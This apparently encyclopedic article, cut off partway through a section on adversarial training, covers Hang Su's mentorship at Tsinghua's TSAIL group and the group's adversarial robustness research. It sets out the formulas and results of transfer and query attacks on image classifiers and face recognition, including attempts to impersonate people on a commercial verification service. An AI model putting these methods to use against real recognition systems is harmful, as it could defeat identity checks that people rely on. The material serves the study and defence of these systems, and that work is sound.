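# Hang Su as a mentor, and the influence of Tsinghua's adversarial robustness group

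## Hang Su's part in training the Tsinghua robustness researchers

Hang Su (苏航) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on machine learning, computer vision and AI safety. Since 2018 he has co-written many papers on adversarial robustness, the study of how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Three doctoral students contributed to most of the best-known of these papers: Yinpeng Dong (董胤蓬), Tianyu Pang (庞天宇) and Xiao Yang (杨啸). All three took their degrees in TSAIL, the Tsinghua machine learning group led by their adviser, Jun Zhu (朱军). Su's part in their training is less well documented than Zhu's and has to be pieced together from a thesis, some author lists and the students' own writing.

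### Attacks and defences in outline

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026), a TSAIL project page, describes the change as noise that people cannot perceive. Take a photograph x that a classifier f correctly labels y. The attacker looks for a second image x′ such that

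f(x′) ≠ y, while ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The ∞ sign means the cap applies to each pixel value separately. If values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each value may move up or down by at most 8, which is hard to see. Some researchers cap the total size of the change instead. An attack result means very little without a stated budget, because anyone can fool a classifier by painting over the picture.

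In *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, a talk from his student years, Pang used the difference between average and worst cases to explain why a model with excellent test scores can fail this way. Test scores measure how the model does on ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for the rare ones that make it fail.

How an attacker finds adversarial examples depends on what he knows. In a white-box attack, he has the model's internal parameters, so he can calculate the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error. He changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out. In a black-box attack, he has no access to the parameters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*, divide black-box attacks into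 query attacks and transfer attacks. In a query attack, the attacker sends many slightly different images to the target and learns from its outputs, which in the hardest version are only the final decisions. In a transfer attack, he builds the example without querying the target, using white-box access to a model of his own, and then uses it on the target. This can work because separately trained models often make similar mistakes. Transfer attacks were not very reliable when the Tsinghua students started, and in his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning*, Dong (2021) listed the low success rate of black-box attacks first among the problems he set out to solve.

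On the defending side, the method that matters most for this group's work is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the resulting examples correctly. In symbols, one looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction is, and δ is the perturbation. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training. *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (2023) classes this as a heuristic defence, meaning that it tends to help in practice but comes without a guarantee. It also depends on the attack inside the loop. If those examples are too much alike, the model may learn to resist them and little else, a weakness that Dong took up in his thesis.

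### From cell images to TSAIL

Su worked in other fields before adversarial robustness. His Tsinghua University faculty profile, *Hang Su*, lists three degrees in electronic engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ending with a doctorate in 2014. His early papers were on microscope images of cells and on crowds in surveillance video. With Zhaozheng Yin, Seungil Huh and Takeo Kanade, he restored images that the optics had distorted and marked out which parts of an image were cells, using methods that need a person to label only some of the data. One of these papers won him a Young Investigator Award at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in 2012. With Hua Yang, Shibao Zheng and others, he modelled the movement of a crowd as the flow of a viscous fluid, which won a best paper award at another conference the same year.

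Su and Zhu had co-written a paper on cell segmentation by 2015. At Tsinghua, Su's interests moved toward interpretable machine learning, or explaining what a network has learned, and later toward safety. According to *Hang Su*, a short biography from the International Telecommunication Union, he is an associate professor, has served as an area chair for NeurIPS, and chairs the working group for IEEE 7018, a standard on the safety and trustworthiness of pretrained generative models.

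The group he joined often took on undergraduates. Tsinghua University's *Alumni* lists 41 former members of TSAIL, 23 of whom were undergraduates, and six of those undergraduates went on to doctorates at Stanford. Dong, Pang and Yang are not on the list, but Dong's start in research fits the pattern.

### The supervision record

No record shows that Su formally co-supervised the three students. The title page of Dong's thesis names one supervisor, Zhu, in both Chinese and English. Zhu wrote the supervisor's assessment and sat on the defence committee, which did not include Su. Pang put "Advisor: Jun Zhu" on the title slide of his seminar talk, and Yang names only Zhu as his adviser. All three also worked as teaching assistants on Zhu's courses.

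In the acknowledgements of his thesis (page 104), Dong thanks Zhu at some length, then Bo Zhang, a senior professor, and then Su for his careful guidance. He writes in Chinese that Su "poured effort into all my work during the doctorate" and made constructive suggestions, and that through constant discussion Su "helped me settle my research direction and plan my research path."

That is quite strong, but Dong also credits Zhu with helping him find a research direction that interested him at the start of his doctorate. He writes that Zhu showed him how to do research, and calls him a model for his life ahead. The two statements about direction are compatible. Perhaps Zhu helped him choose the field and Su helped him choose the problems within it, though that is a guess. Either way, by Dong's account, Su did not set his course alone.

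People also tend to thank everybody in acknowledgements, but Dong's carry some weight because he thanks people for different things. He credits Zhang with helping him understand the value of research and develop taste in it, and he thanks the laboratory's other teachers together for providing a free environment. Su is the only person he credits with working on everything he did as a doctoral student, a claim readers can check against the papers.

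There is no such testimony from the other two students, Pang and Yang, whose thesis acknowledgements have not come to light. The closest evidence from Pang is the title slide of *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a talk he gave at Alibaba Security in March 2021. It lists Zhu and Su side by side under "Joint work with", above Dong, Yang and two other students. The slide shows that Su was a senior collaborator, but not that he taught Pang.

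### What the author lists add

Su and Dong were publishing together well before either of them wrote about adversarial examples. Dong was an undergraduate at Tsinghua from August 2013 to July 2017, and Su first brought him into his own area of research. In 2016 Dong co-authored two papers with Su as first author, one on predicting how crowds move with recurrent neural networks and one on semi-supervised learning, both close to Su's earlier work in Shanghai. They published another crowd paper led by Su in 2017. That same year Dong was first author, with Su second, on a paper about making neural networks easier to interpret by tying their internal features to words that people use. Zhu was also an author on all four papers.

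Su's interest in interpretability also carried over into the robustness research, probably more clearly than Su's other interests. In 2019, Dong, Su, Zhu and others presented a workshop paper on using adversarial examples to make networks more interpretable. A Chinese journal article on the same theme, which Dong's thesis dates to 2020, is by Dong, Su and Zhu alone.

The table sorts the group's better-known robustness papers by whether Su is an author. Where several people share first authorship, it names the person listed first.

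| Paper | Venue | First author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With Su** | | | |
| *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* | CVPR 2018 | Dong | transfer attack |
| *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* | CVPR 2019 | Dong | transfer attack on defended models |
| *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* | CVPR 2019 | Dong | query attack |
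| *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* | NeurIPS 2019 | Shuyu Cheng | queries and transfer combined |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* | CVPR 2020 | Dong | measurement |
| *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* | NeurIPS 2020 | Dong | adversarial training |
| *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* | NeurIPS 2020 | Pang | adversarial training |
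| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* | ICLR 2021 | Pang | adversarial training |
| *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* | ICCV 2021 | Yang | hiding faces from recognition systems |
| *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* | ICLR 2022 | Dong | adversarial training |
| **Without Su** | | | |
| *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* | CVPR 2018 | Fangzhou Liao | cleaning the input |
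| *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* | ICML 2018 | Pang | classifier design |
| *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* | NeurIPS 2018 | Pang | detection |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* | ICML 2019 | Pang | defence with several models |
| *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* | ICLR 2020 | Pang | training loss |
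| *Mixup Inference* | ICLR 2020 | Pang | defence at test time |
| *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* | ECCV 2020 | Yang | attack on face detection |
| *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* | ICML 2022 | Pang | training objective |

Dong's papers support his acknowledgement. Su is an author on every paper that Dong led from 2017 through 2023. Dong's thesis has five technical chapters, each based on a different conference paper that Su co-wrote. Su also co-wrote twelve of the fifteen papers that Dong lists as products of his doctorate, and Dong was not the first author of the other three. Zhu, Dong and Su are the first three names on a Chinese patent granted in April 2021.

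Pang, by contrast, led five robustness papers between 2018 and the spring of 2020 without Su as a co-author. In those years he worked with Su on projects that other students led, such as the momentum attack. Su became a regular co-author on papers Pang led in late 2020, starting with the hypersphere and *Bag of Tricks* papers, though he is not on all the later ones. The author lists give no evidence that Su shaped Pang's early ideas about how to build a robust classifier.

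Yang falls somewhere in between. His earliest paper, on recognizing people from rough facial sketches, came out in 2018, about two years before his first papers with TSAIL. Su was the second author, and the last was Shibao Zheng, who had co-written Su's crowd papers in Shanghai. Yang clearly knew Su's work at first hand before he became known for robustness research. Su may have been his way into the Tsinghua group, though no one has said so publicly. Yang later led several papers on attacking and protecting face recognition, most of them with Su.

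Su's co-authorship shows that the other authors agreed he had contributed enough to be named, but not what he contributed. He might have suggested the problem, argued over drafts every week, found the computing time, or read the paper once before the deadline. Many of these papers list the students first, then Su, then Zhu. Machine learning papers usually put the head of the group last, and often put a second senior adviser just before. That second custom is loose, so Su's place in the list is only weak evidence that he was a senior adviser on these papers.

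Su's name on a paper is still informative, because TSAIL did not list every member of staff on every paper, as some laboratories do. If it had, Su would be on Pang's early papers. His name on every paper Dong led is therefore some evidence that he mentored Dong in particular. His absence from Pang's early papers is weaker evidence that he did not mentor Pang, since a person can give a student good advice without becoming a co-author.

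Other people were teaching these students too. Dong spent the summer of 2016 with Fernando De la Torre at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Intel Labs China in 2017 with Jianguo Li, a co-author of the momentum paper. Pang collaborated with Stefano Ermon of Stanford in 2020, and Yang was an intern at Tencent AI Lab from June 2018 to April 2019. The students also taught one another. Dong thanks Pang, Yang and four other students by name for close collaboration, and the three entered international attack-and-defence contests in student teams whose membership changed, beginning with the NeurIPS contest of 2017. Some of what looks like mentoring in the finished papers may have been the result of a few gifted people of about the same age sharing a laboratory.

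### Where the students went

Dong has stayed at Tsinghua. According to his university staff profile, *Yinpeng DONG*, he completed his doctorate in 2022, spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher in the computer science department, and became an assistant professor at the new College of AI in February 2025. He now works mainly on the safety and alignment of large models.

Pang, whose first degree was in mathematics and physics, also finished his doctorate in 2022 and then became a senior research scientist at Sea AI Lab in Singapore. He left for the Chinese technology company Tencent at the start of 2026, announcing the move on social media on January 29, according to TMTPost's *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*. Hunyuan is Tencent's family of large models, and KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan* reported that he was to lead its work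 on multimodal reinforcement learning from February 4. On November 2, 2026, DoNews' *消息称腾讯混元强化学习负责人庞天宇离职* reported that he had left, most likely to start a company. That report relies on a blogger's post citing an unnamed insider, so it is best to treat the departure as unconfirmed.

Yang received his doctorate in June 2023, along with Tsinghua's award for outstanding dissertations. His current position is unclear. He continued to publish with his old colleagues, including a 2025 paper with Dong and Zhu on training language models to reason about safety before they answer.

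Yichi Zhang, the first author of that paper, belongs to the next generation of students. He finished his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2022 and began a doctorate there, again with Zhu as his adviser. Zhang writes that he works closely with Su and Dong. Dong's acknowledgements describe a similar arrangement a few years earlier, with Zhu as adviser and Su working alongside, but Dong now shares Su's role. Su and Dong are both authors on Zhang's 2024 papers about multimodal models. Dong and Zhu are the corresponding authors on the 2025 paper, and Su is not on it.

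## Momentum attacks and the work that grew from them

The best-known attack to come out of the group, the momentum iterative method or MI-FGSM, changes one line of an older attack. The starting point is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy presented in 2015. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value goes up or down by the full budget ε. The iterative version, I-FGSM, splits the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T and recalculates the gradient after each one.

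Recalculating the gradient at each step helps against the model the attacker holds. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, built examples on an image classifier called Inception v3. I-FGSM fooled it every time and FGSM 72.3% of the time, but FGSM's examples worked better on other models. They argue that FGSM underfits the model because it assumes the loss is linear across the whole budget, which is often wrong. I-FGSM, in their account, follows one model's loss so closely that its examples become specific to that model, much as a classifier overfits when it memorises its training data. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell.

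### Adding up the gradients

Momentum is an old trick from optimization. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running total g and follows that:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + gradient / (L1 norm of the gradient)

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1)), kept within the budget.

The L1 norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing by it stops one unusually large gradient from outweighing the rest. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. Dong and his co-authors tried values from 0 to 2 and got the best transfer at around 1.

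A two-pixel image is enough to show the effect. In this example, μ = 1 and α = 1, and we assume for simplicity that both methods use the same three gradients.

| Step | Normalised gradient | Plain move | Running total | Momentum move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+1, −1) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+1, +1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (1.9, 0.5) | (+1, +1) |
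| Sum of moves | | (3, 1) | | (3, 3) |

In the second step, the gradient for the second pixel points the other way, so the plain method moves the pixel back. With momentum, the earlier 0.4 outweighs the −0.3, and the pixel keeps moving in its original direction.

Dong and colleagues give two possible reasons why momentum helps on a different model. They measured how similar successive perturbations were and found them more alike with momentum. Separately trained models have similar decision boundaries, but each also has irregular regions of its own, and a steadier path is less likely to get stuck in one. The simpler possibility is that steady steps may add up to a bigger overall change. In the example, both results respect a cap of 3 per pixel, but (3, 3) is about 4.2 from the starting point and (3, 1) only about 3.2. The paper does not separate the two explanations. Momentum also does much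 better in its tests that cap the total change instead, but these don't settle the matter, because fixed-length steps that keep changing direction finish nearer to where they began.

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the models classified correctly. The attack ran for ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples built on Inception v3 that fooled each model.

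| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on the other ordinary models without reducing it on Inception v3. The result in the last row was still a failure in practice.

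### Attacking several models at once

An example that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. Yanpei Liu and others had already shown this by averaging the models' predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead, the raw scores that a classifier gives each label before it converts them into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁·l₁(x) + … + w_K·l_K(x), with weights that sum to 1.

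The attacker averages the logits of several models, because logits show how large the margin is even when the probability is close to 100%, and runs the momentum attack on the average as if it were a single model. With three models in the average and Inception v3 held out as the target, this fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. Attacks using only one of the three models fooled it at most 69.8% of the time.

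Averaging also worked to some extent against adversarially trained models. The best success rate on a held-out model was 40.3%, compared with 18.7% for I-FGSM using the same average. It helped that two of the six averaged models had gone through the same kind of adversarial training as the target. Still, this kind of training was then about the strongest defence available for ImageNet, and many people had thought it safe from transfer attacks.

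### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) in which every attack ran against every defence. The organisers used 5,000 images that no entrant had seen and limited the size of the perturbations to values chosen at random between 4 and 16. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports 91 entries for the non-targeted attack, where any wrong label counts, and 65 for the targeted attack, which must produce a particular label. The TSAIL team won both attack tracks with momentum and averaged logits, and won the defence track with a network that removes the perturbation.

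TSAIL won the non-targeted contest narrowly, fooling the defences 78.2% of the time to the runner-up's 77.7%. Both were far above the FGSM baseline of 34.6%. The runner-up's attack was more dependable, since its lowest success rate against any single defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's. The targeted win was clearer, 40.2% to 36.9%, but the team had seen no transfer in targeted attacks and so aimed at several widely used public models. Its score probably owed much to rivals who had built their defences on those models.

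The official report lists the team as Dong, Pang, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Zhu and Xiaolin Hu. Su is not listed, though he is the fourth of seven authors on the momentum paper. He may have joined when the team was turning its contest entry into a paper, or advised the team without entering the contest.

### Smoothing the gradient to get past defences

A rival team soon improved on the winning attack. Cihang Xie and others had come second in the defence track by randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it. They then used the same idea for attack, calculating each gradient on a randomly resized copy. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), this "diverse inputs" method combined with momentum fooled a set of top contest defences and official baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning momentum entry.

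The Tsinghua students' next transfer attack started from a question about why defended models resisted. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, mapped which parts of a picture different models relied on. Ordinary models mostly relied on the same regions, and defended models on different ones. A perturbation fitted closely to the first set of regions would therefore tend to miss the second. Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that still works when the picture shifts by a few pixels. The attacker maximises

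Σ w_ij · J(T_ij(x′), y),

where J is the loss, T_ij shifts the image by i pixels one way and j the other, and w_ij gives large shifts less weight.

Done literally, shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction would need 225 gradients at every step. The paper's shortcut relies on a property of convolutional networks, which respond in nearly the same way to an object wherever it sits. If so, the gradient for a shifted picture is about the same as for the original. The attacker can calculate it once, shift copies of it and take their weighted average, which is the same as blurring the gradient with a kernel W. The step becomes

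x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(W ∗ gradient),

where ∗ stands for the blurring. To add momentum, the attacker puts the blurred gradient into the running total. Success rose with the size of the kernel up to about 15 by 15 pixels and then levelled off.

Examples built on four models together fooled eight defended models about 46% of the time on average with momentum alone, and 73% of the time when blurring was added. Adding blurring to the diverse-inputs attack raised its average from 62% to 82%. One of the eight defended models was the students' own prize-winning denoiser, which momentum alone fooled 38.6% of the time and the best combination fooled 82.6% of the time. None of the four source models had any defence, so the attackers needed no knowledge of the defended models.

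Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found that actually shifting the image worked better than the shortcut of blurring the gradient. In a newer benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, blurring with momentum succeeds 38.8% of the time on average over 13 models and defences, barely more than the 38.3% for momentum alone. Blurring raises success from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, but lowers it on three of the four vision transformers, a newer kind of network than those the students had tested. It is a specialised tool for defended models, as Dong and his co-authors had presented it.

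### Face recognition

A transfer attack needs a substitute model, and the owner of a commercial face recognition system may reveal only whether two faces match. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) studied this setting in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. The attacker wants either to go unrecognised or to pass for someone else. With no gradient to follow, he starts from an image that already fools the system, makes random changes that bring it closer to the original photograph, and keeps those that still fool the system. Purely random changes almost never help. The researchers prove that with n pixel values the chance of an improvement is at most proportional to 1/n². Their method therefore pulls each change toward the original and uses past successes to choose where in the image to search.

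The authors tested it on three well-known face recognition models. After 5,000 queries, its images had about a thirtieth of the distortion of the next-best method's. After 100,000 queries, the next-best method's distortion was less than twice as high, so the attack's main advantage was reaching low distortion in fewer queries, which matters if a service limits or charges for them.

They also tried to impersonate people on Tencent's public face verification service, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries for each. Their attack succeeded with about a sixth of the distortion of the better rival attack. Ten pairs is a very small test, however. The distortion was also roughly 65 to 170 times what it took to fool the laboratory models with the same number of queries, so the commercial system was evidently much harder to fool with subtle changes. Dong did most of this work as an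 intern at Tencent AI Lab. The paper has seven authors, including researchers from the lab, and Su is listed second.

All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone standing in front of a camera has to wear the perturbation instead, for instance as a printed patch, while the angle and the light change. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), Xiao Yang, Dong, Pang, Su, Zhu and colleagues built a simulator from three-dimensional face models, which lets a tester try out these changes without photographing people repeatedly. Patches designed to account for the simulated changes, using a method called Face3DAdv, worked significantly better both in simulation and on real faces, including against models whose parameters the attacker did not have. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face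 Recognition* (2023) replaced flat patches with textured three-dimensional shapes. Yang also led the paper on RobFR, a benchmark for the robustness of face recognition.

### Where momentum ranks now

Many researchers have since modified the momentum step. In the Nesterov version (NI-FGSM), the attacker calculates the gradient at the point where the running total would next move the image. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) corrects each gradient using the average gradient at nearby points. Some of these changes help very little. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the fixed step with an adaptive one, and its examples built on a ResNet-34 fooled Inception v3 38.4% of the time, compared with 36.8% for ordinary momentum. Adding the same change to variance tuning raised the success rate by 0.6 points.

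Used on its own, the 2018 method, MI-FGSM, now ranks well below the leading attacks. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues ran 27 gradient-based attacks under the same settings, with examples built on a ResNet-50. Twenty of the other 26 had a higher average success rate than MI-FGSM, one tied with it and five were lower, including FGSM and I-FGSM. Variance tuning reached 52.7%. The best of the 27, MEF, reached 77.5% by looking for places where the loss stays high all around the image. OPS, which also varies the input and the operations applied to it, reached 91.2%. These averages include results on the ResNet-50 itself, which nearly every attack fools almost every time, and this raises the weaker methods' averages most.

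Researchers still use the method more than the ranking suggests, often as a component of other attacks. Xiaosen Wang and his co-authors made it the default base for most of the other kinds of attack they tested, and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) builds it into every attack it compares.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues have questioned how attacks are compared and ranked. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), they complained that researchers often add a new method to an old one without comparing it fully with similar methods. A larger study by Zhao and others, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), tested 23 attacks against 11 defences. It found that unequal settings had made earlier comparisons misleading, and that the diverse-inputs attack of 2018 beat the similar attacks that came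 after it.

Comparisons between attacks often give them unequal amounts of computation. Averaging gradients over several altered copies of an image takes several times the computation at each step, and it improves transfer whatever else is new in the method. In the 2026 benchmark, the diverse-inputs attack averages 49.6%, and a version that uses several copies at once averages 68.1%. MI-FGSM calculates one gradient per step, while variance tuning and many other successors sample a neighbourhood of points, so extra computation probably explains some of the gap between them.

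Differences between versions of momentum can also vanish once an attack has other effective components. When Li and colleagues combined three versions with the best set of image alterations they could find, the target models had average accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. The original version came last, 0.04 percentage points behind the best. The stopping point matters too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found that momentum examples transferred best partway through the run, so a comparison at a fixed number of steps may measure one attack at its peak and another past it.

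The choice of target models can make transfer attacks in general look more effective than they are. Most early papers, including the Tsinghua ones, tested transfer from one convolutional network to another. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. The ranking of the attacks changed, and no single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

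The most direct criticism of the momentum results concerns the budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a budget of 16 out of 255 can damage a picture enough to lower any model's accuracy, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean the models share a weakness. They recommend using a budget of 4 and counting only images that every model classified correctly beforehand. The momentum paper met the second condition in its main experiment, but nearly all its figures, and those for the translation-invariant attack, come from a budget of 16. Comparing two attacks at the same budget only partly answers the objection, because momentum tends to use more of the budget. Momentum does outperform I-FGSM, but these comparisons don't separate how much of its lead comes from a better direction and how much from a bigger change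 to the picture.

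## Measuring robustness and training for it

Results at a single budget can mislead about defences as well as attacks. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the budget and on how long the attacker keeps trying. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes two teams that reached different conclusions because they had used different budgets. One found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and the other found no advantage.

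### Robustness curves

The Tsinghua group's answer was to plot the whole range. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a paper that appeared at CVPR in 2020 under a slightly longer title, draw two kinds of robustness curve. One shows accuracy as the budget grows. For each image x they search for r(x), the smallest budget at which the attack works, and then

accuracy at budget ε = share of test images with r(x) > ε,

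where r(x) is 0 if the model gets the image wrong anyway. If five images have values of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8. The other curve fixes the budget and shows accuracy as the number of attack steps or queries grows. A defence that collapses after 100 steps ends with the same score as one that collapses after 10, but it costs the attacker more.

They tested eight models on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and another eight on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper lists 15 attacks, but three appear twice, as white-box and as transfer attacks, so there are 12 distinct methods, including the group's own MI-FGSM. They included some defences that other researchers had already broken. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255. NES is a query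 attack that estimates the gradient from the model's output probabilities.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| RSE (random noise in the network) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 |
| ADP (Pang's diverse ensemble) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

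PGD-AT trains on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM from a random starting point. TRADES adds an explicit balance between accuracy and robustness. ADP looks as robust as PGD-AT when tested only with FGSM, and RSE looks the most robust when tested only with NES, because its random outputs spoil the attacker's gradient estimates.

The ranking of defences can also change as the budget grows. On a scale from 0 to 1, TRADES does better than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 and worse at 0.15. This matters little in practice, because those budgets are about 13 and 38 out of 255, and both models were trained for only 8. Liu and his co-authors later found a more useful example in two versions of ResNet-152, one trained against a budget of 16 and the other against 4. At a budget of 4, the version trained against 16 was 41.0% accurate and the other was 46.7% accurate,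 but at 8 the version trained against 16 did better.

Dong and his co-authors found the adversarially trained models the most robust overall, even against attacks that limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, their earlier momentum method and diverse inputs transferred no better than I-FGSM, although both helped on ImageNet. They suspect that I-FGSM can overfit the substitute model more when images are larger.

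A curve is still only as good as the attack behind it. If the attack is weak, the curve is too high everywhere.

### ARES and the contests with Alibaba

The group ran these experiments on its own software, ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), because existing toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox did not cover everything it wanted to test. ARES is now public. Other researchers soon knew of it. *RoBIC* (2021), which presents a competing benchmark, lists ARES as an existing one and criticizes papers for rarely stating their attack settings.

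In 2021 Alibaba and Tsinghua used ARES to run a white-box contest alongside CVPR. Entrants wrote attacks against 13 defended models on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, and were scored on the average share of images the models misclassified. According to *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), the winning team scored 51.10% in the final stage, ahead of 1,680 others. Its attack learned good starting directions for each model and dropped images that were too hard to attack.

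A second contest dropped the budget. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes how entrants could change a picture as much as they liked, as long as people still saw the same object in it. In the final, five people judged each successful picture for meaning and quality. The winners combined momentum, diverse inputs and the translation-invariant blur, and raised the budget only until the picture fooled models they had kept aside for checking. Xiao Yang's team, which included Yichi Zhang, came second. It had the lowest success rates of the top five in the earlier rounds, but its pictures looked good.

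Sources disagree on how many teams took part in this contest. Chen and his co-authors, who include Su, Dong and Pang, count 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams, but the winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), gives 1,559 teams. The higher team count may include teams that registered but never submitted anything.

### The larger ImageNet study

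Liu and colleagues published ARES-Bench, the group's most extensive benchmark, in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025. Su was the corresponding author, a clearer sign of responsibility than his place in most of the group's author lists. Chang Liu, one of the two lead authors, and Shibao Zheng, the last author, were both at Su's old university in Shanghai.

They compared 55 models on both adversarial robustness and what they call natural robustness, meaning accuracy on sketches, blurred photographs, odd viewpoints and other images unlike the training data. Architecture mattered a great deal. With adversarial training and a budget of 4, a ResNet-50 kept 34.1% accuracy, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and the transformer Swin-L 62.3%. Modern design seems to matter more than the choice between convolutions and transformers. The two-point gap between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L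 is too small to show which is more robust, since the test used only 1,000 images and each figure could easily be off by two or three points.

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, greatly improved natural robustness. The large vision transformer ViT-L's average score over ten test sets, three of them ordinary, rose from 35.4% to 57.4%. Pre-training did much less for adversarial robustness. Starting adversarial training from a pre-trained Swin-B sped up training but left the final robust accuracy almost unchanged (57.4% against 57.3%), and starting from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, reduced a ViT-B's robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

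Liu and his co-authors also report a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. They call it "inherent", which is too strong, because adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's average on the ten test sets from 51.0% to 44.4% but raised ViT-B's from 35.8% to 39.1%. The effect also depends on the type of image. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better on art and cartoons (40.3% against 35.4%) and worse on unusual viewpoints (7.5% against 12.5%), probably because it relied more on shape and less on texture.

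### A bag of tricks

Benchmarks compare finished models, so a difference between two defences may come from how researchers trained them. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) began with other researchers' finding that plain PGD-AT, stopped early, did as well as almost all the later improvements on it, including TRADES. This was puzzling because the TRADES code also stopped early. When Pang and his co-authors compared the code, they found differences in several basic settings.

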